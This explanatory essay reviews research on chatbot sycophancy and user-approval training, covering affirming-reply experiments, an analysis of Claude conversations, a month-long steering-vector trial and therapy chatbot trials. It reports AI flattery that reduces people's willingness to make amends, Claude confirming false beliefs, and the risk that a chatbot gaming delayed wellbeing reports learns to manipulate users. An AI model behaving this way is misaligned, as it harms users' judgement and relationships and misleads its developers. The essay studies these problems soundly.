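Simulated users can't show how approval-seeking replies affect people. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments that tested these effects on 2,405 people in the United States.

In the first two experiments, participants read about a dilemma from a Reddit forum and imagined being the person the forum's users had judged to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either affirmed that person's actions or said they were wrong. One experiment also varied how friendly the reply sounded, and the other varied whether participants believed a person or an AI had written it.

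The preprint *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports a third experiment in which 800 people recalled a real conflict from their lives and discussed it with GPT-4o for eight rounds. One version of the chatbot had instructions to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as unreasonable, unjustified and morally unacceptable.

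The table shows the estimated effect of affirming replies compared with disapproving ones, on seven-point scales.

| Measure | Dilemma, with tone varied | Dilemma, with stated author varied | Live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
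| Likelihood of using the adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Participants gave higher ratings to the replies that made them less willing to apologise, improve the situation or change their own behaviour. When they wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% apologised or admitted fault after a disapproving reply, compared with 50% after an affirming one.

A reward model trained on those quality ratings would give higher scores to the affirming chatbot's replies. The person whose sister stopped speaking to them after the funeral might give a thumbs-up to "You did nothing wrong" and then never make the call that could get them speaking again.

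The comparison lacked a neutral chatbot, which is an important gap because some of the difference may come from the disapproving chatbot making people doubt themselves, rather than from the affirming one making them more certain. Cheng and colleagues found that people often took neutral replies as affirming. In the live chats, nobody established who had been at fault, and a person who did nothing wrong may have no reason to apologise. The written dilemmas are clearer because the forum had blamed the person. All three experiments measured intentions shortly after the exchange, so they don't show whether anyone reconciled.

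A friendly tone did not change the effect of affirmation on people's judgement. Friendly replies that disapproved still left people more willing to make amends than friendly replies that affirmed them. This suggests that developers of supportive chatbots could keep the warmth and reduce the endorsement, which lay raters often fail to notice. Telling participants that an AI had written the reply lowered their trust in it but did not weaken its influence.

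### Approval in real conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for a similar conflict between approval and benefit in real use. It analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, using a tool that summarises conversations to protect users' privacy. The aim was to find exchanges that could distort users' beliefs, replace their moral judgement, or lead them to act against their values.

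The most common severe risk, that of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Such risks were more common in personal areas such as relationships. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk received a thumbs-up more often than average. These conversations may have differed in subject or in the kind of person who rated them, so the figures don't show that people approved because of the risk. A reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies did not reliably discourage the risky ones.

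Some users sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had written and soon regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". A rating collected a day later might have reflected their regret. But most users who had acted on false beliefs that Claude confirmed kept believing them, at least within the same conversation. If asked later whether the chatbot had helped, those users could easily give it another thumbs-up.

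### Four weeks with a friendlier chatbot

The experiments by Cheng and colleagues involved a single reply or conversation. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) enrolled 2,028 adults in the United Kingdom, who talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

The chatbot was Llama-3.1-70B with an added steering vector, a set of numbers that shifts a model's internal calculations in a particular direction. Kirk and colleagues trained the vector with a variant of DPO. In the chosen replies, the chatbot tried to form a relationship, for example by showing emotion or talking about itself, and in the rejected ones it kept its distance. They then turned the vector up or down to produce five versions, from cold and formal to very friendly. They randomly assigned each participant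 to one version and to either emotional topics or debates about government policy.

The table compares the relationship-seeking versions with the relationship-avoiding ones, on scales from 0 to 100.

| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was, first session | +11 |
| How engaging the chatbot was, twentieth session | +4 |
| How helpful it was, average over the month | +0.2 |
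| Feeling understood | +10.3 |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |

Ratings from the first session would have overstated the friendly versions' lasting advantage almost threefold, as people gradually came to like the friendly versions less and the distant ones more. Sadness at the end of each week's conversations grew, and grew faster with the friendly versions. About 23% of participants became more attached to the chatbot while liking it less. Kirk and colleagues estimate that giving 23 people a friendly version instead of a distant one would lead one more of them to show this pattern.

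After a month, the friendly versions had left people no measurably better or worse off than the distant versions. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in emotional health, a combined score for wellbeing, depression and anxiety, ran from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations, so any real difference is probably very small. Loneliness and social connection didn't differ significantly either. The friendly versions improved people's mood immediately after a conversation, but this advantage shrank over the month.

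After a month, people who discussed emotional topics with the chatbot had slightly worse emotional health than those who debated policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. They were no worse off than people in a separate study who had talked to the chatbot only once, though the researchers did not assign people to the two studies at random. The emotional conversations probably neither helped much nor caused harm.

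The trial's participants were members of the general public, many of whom may have had no particular need for support, and the chatbot wasn't designed as a treatment. The trial is good evidence that a more appealing personality doesn't by itself improve wellbeing, but it is much weaker evidence about chatbots built to help people who are ill.

### Therabot

Therabot is a chatbot from Dartmouth College built for mental health treatment. In *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau randomly assigned 210 adults with major depression, generalised anxiety disorder or a high risk of an eating disorder to use Therabot or join a waiting list. According to The Brighter Side's *World’s first therapy chatbot proves AI can provide ‘gold-standard’ care*, the treatment lasted four weeks, and nearly 75% of the Therabot group had no other mental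 health treatment at the time.

Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) reports that users' symptoms of depression fell by an average of 51%, anxiety by 31%, and concerns related to eating disorders by 19%. Some of these people would have improved anyway, so the percentages overstate the chatbot's effect. A National Elf Service review, *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, concludes from the comparison with the waiting list that such a chatbot can reduce clinical symptoms.

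A waiting list is a weak control, though, because people on it get no daily prompts and no new treatment that they expect to help. The trial therefore can't separate the quality of Therabot's replies from the effects of attention and expectation.

Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) also reports that users said they could trust Therabot about as much as a mental health professional. In this trial, approval and benefit went together. People can like a chatbot because it helps them, so it would be a mistake to discard their opinions altogether.

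Dartmouth says Therabot's conversation is based on an original training set that its developers created from current best practice in psychotherapy and CBT. This sounds more like SFT, where experts choose what the chatbot imitates, than training on users' ratings. If SFT was the only method the team used, the trial is strong evidence that a chatbot can help people without preference training for support. It would not show whether adding preference training helps, because no group in the trial used a version with it. The underlying language model may also have already had general preference training.

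More recent trials don't fill this gap. *GenAI-DBT* (2026) randomly assigned 45 university students to a chatbot for practising mindfulness, a general-purpose chatbot or a web page. The mindfulness chatbot used skills from dialectical behaviour therapy, which teaches people to manage strong emotions. Students kept up their weekly practice 71.4% of the time with the mindfulness chatbot, 42.3% with the general-purpose one and 53.3% with the web page. The groups differed less clearly in self-reported mindfulness and emotional control. With about 15 students in each group, the trial could only have detected large effects on wellbeing, but it does show that people can use one format much more than another without a matching difference in how they feel.

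*AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a larger randomised trial of the wellbeing app Flourish, reports preliminary evidence of benefits over a semester, including for mindfulness. When asked about their experience of the app, 58% of participants mentioned that their general wellbeing had improved. Van Swearingen, Hull and Sarma (2026), in *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI*, followed users of the support chatbot Ash for four weeks. They compared users only with their own earlier scores, so improvement could have come from the passage of time, and some of the researchers work for the company that makes Ash. But they discuss inflated self-perception as a possible harm. Few earlier evaluations had monitored it, and the experiments on sycophantic advice give good reason to check for it.

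### What would it take to reward outcomes?

Developers could in principle reward a chatbot for how its users are doing weeks later instead of how much they liked a reply. They would have to choose which outcome to reward, and a poor choice could do harm. If a chatbot were rewarded whenever a user became more willing to apologise, it would learn to urge everyone to apologise, including people whose partners mistreat them.

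Training on outcomes measured after four weeks would also be slow. Ten rounds would take 40 weeks, whereas the simulated conversations used for reinforcement learning are scored as soon as they end. Developers could update the chatbot while they wait, but the results would then be for an older version's replies, and they would lose the advantage of training on fresh ones.

Working out which replies affected a user's wellbeing is even harder. Suppose a user has 20 sessions in a month and receives ten replies in each. Training then has to use one wellbeing score to reward or penalise all 200 replies. If the user's sister phones in the third week, the score may rise regardless of what the chatbot wrote.

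Random differences between people's lives average out in a large enough group. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $d$ standard deviations between two chatbots, a simple trial needs about

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2}$$

people for each chatbot. For a difference of 0.2, that is about 390 people each. For a difference of 0.05, the most that the month-long trial of friendlier chatbots left plausible for emotional health, it is about 6,300. Adjusting for people's wellbeing at the start can reduce these numbers considerably. But the whole trial would still yield one comparison between two chatbots, while PsyCoPref alone has more than 34,000 comparisons between replies.

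Developers would also have to link a distressed person's conversations to their later health. *Who's in Charge?* analysed each conversation separately because of privacy restrictions, so it rarely captured what users did afterwards. Following users over time requires their consent, and those who agree may differ from those who don't. Some will also stop using the chatbot, and usage data look the same whether they left because they felt better or because the chatbot upset them.

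If developers let the chatbot use what they learn about a person, it may also agree with that person more often when it shouldn't. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a one-paragraph profile of the user just before a question. Inappropriate agreement rose by 7 percentage points on average, and by 21 points for GPT-4o Mini. Developers could avoid this by not giving the chatbot access to the outcome records.

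A chatbot can exploit even a delayed reward if the reward depends on what users report. It could learn to persuade people that they are doing well, or to discourage them from admitting that they aren't. Williams and colleagues expect manipulation to become more effective as methods for training over long conversations improve. Their attempts to train over up to ten steps did not produce significantly more harm, but the training was unstable, so this result offers little reassurance.

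An easier change would be to collect ratings later, after the novelty has worn off. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, this would have removed most of the friendly chatbot's early advantage. This would be only a partial fix, because people were also becoming more attached to the chatbot by then, and late ratings may partly reflect that attachment.

Outcomes are more practical as a test of a finished chatbot than as a training reward. Before a full release, a developer can randomly assign consenting users to the old or new version and follow them for several weeks. This takes as many people as training on outcomes would, but only once per release. And because users' answers play no part in training, the chatbot can't learn to influence them.
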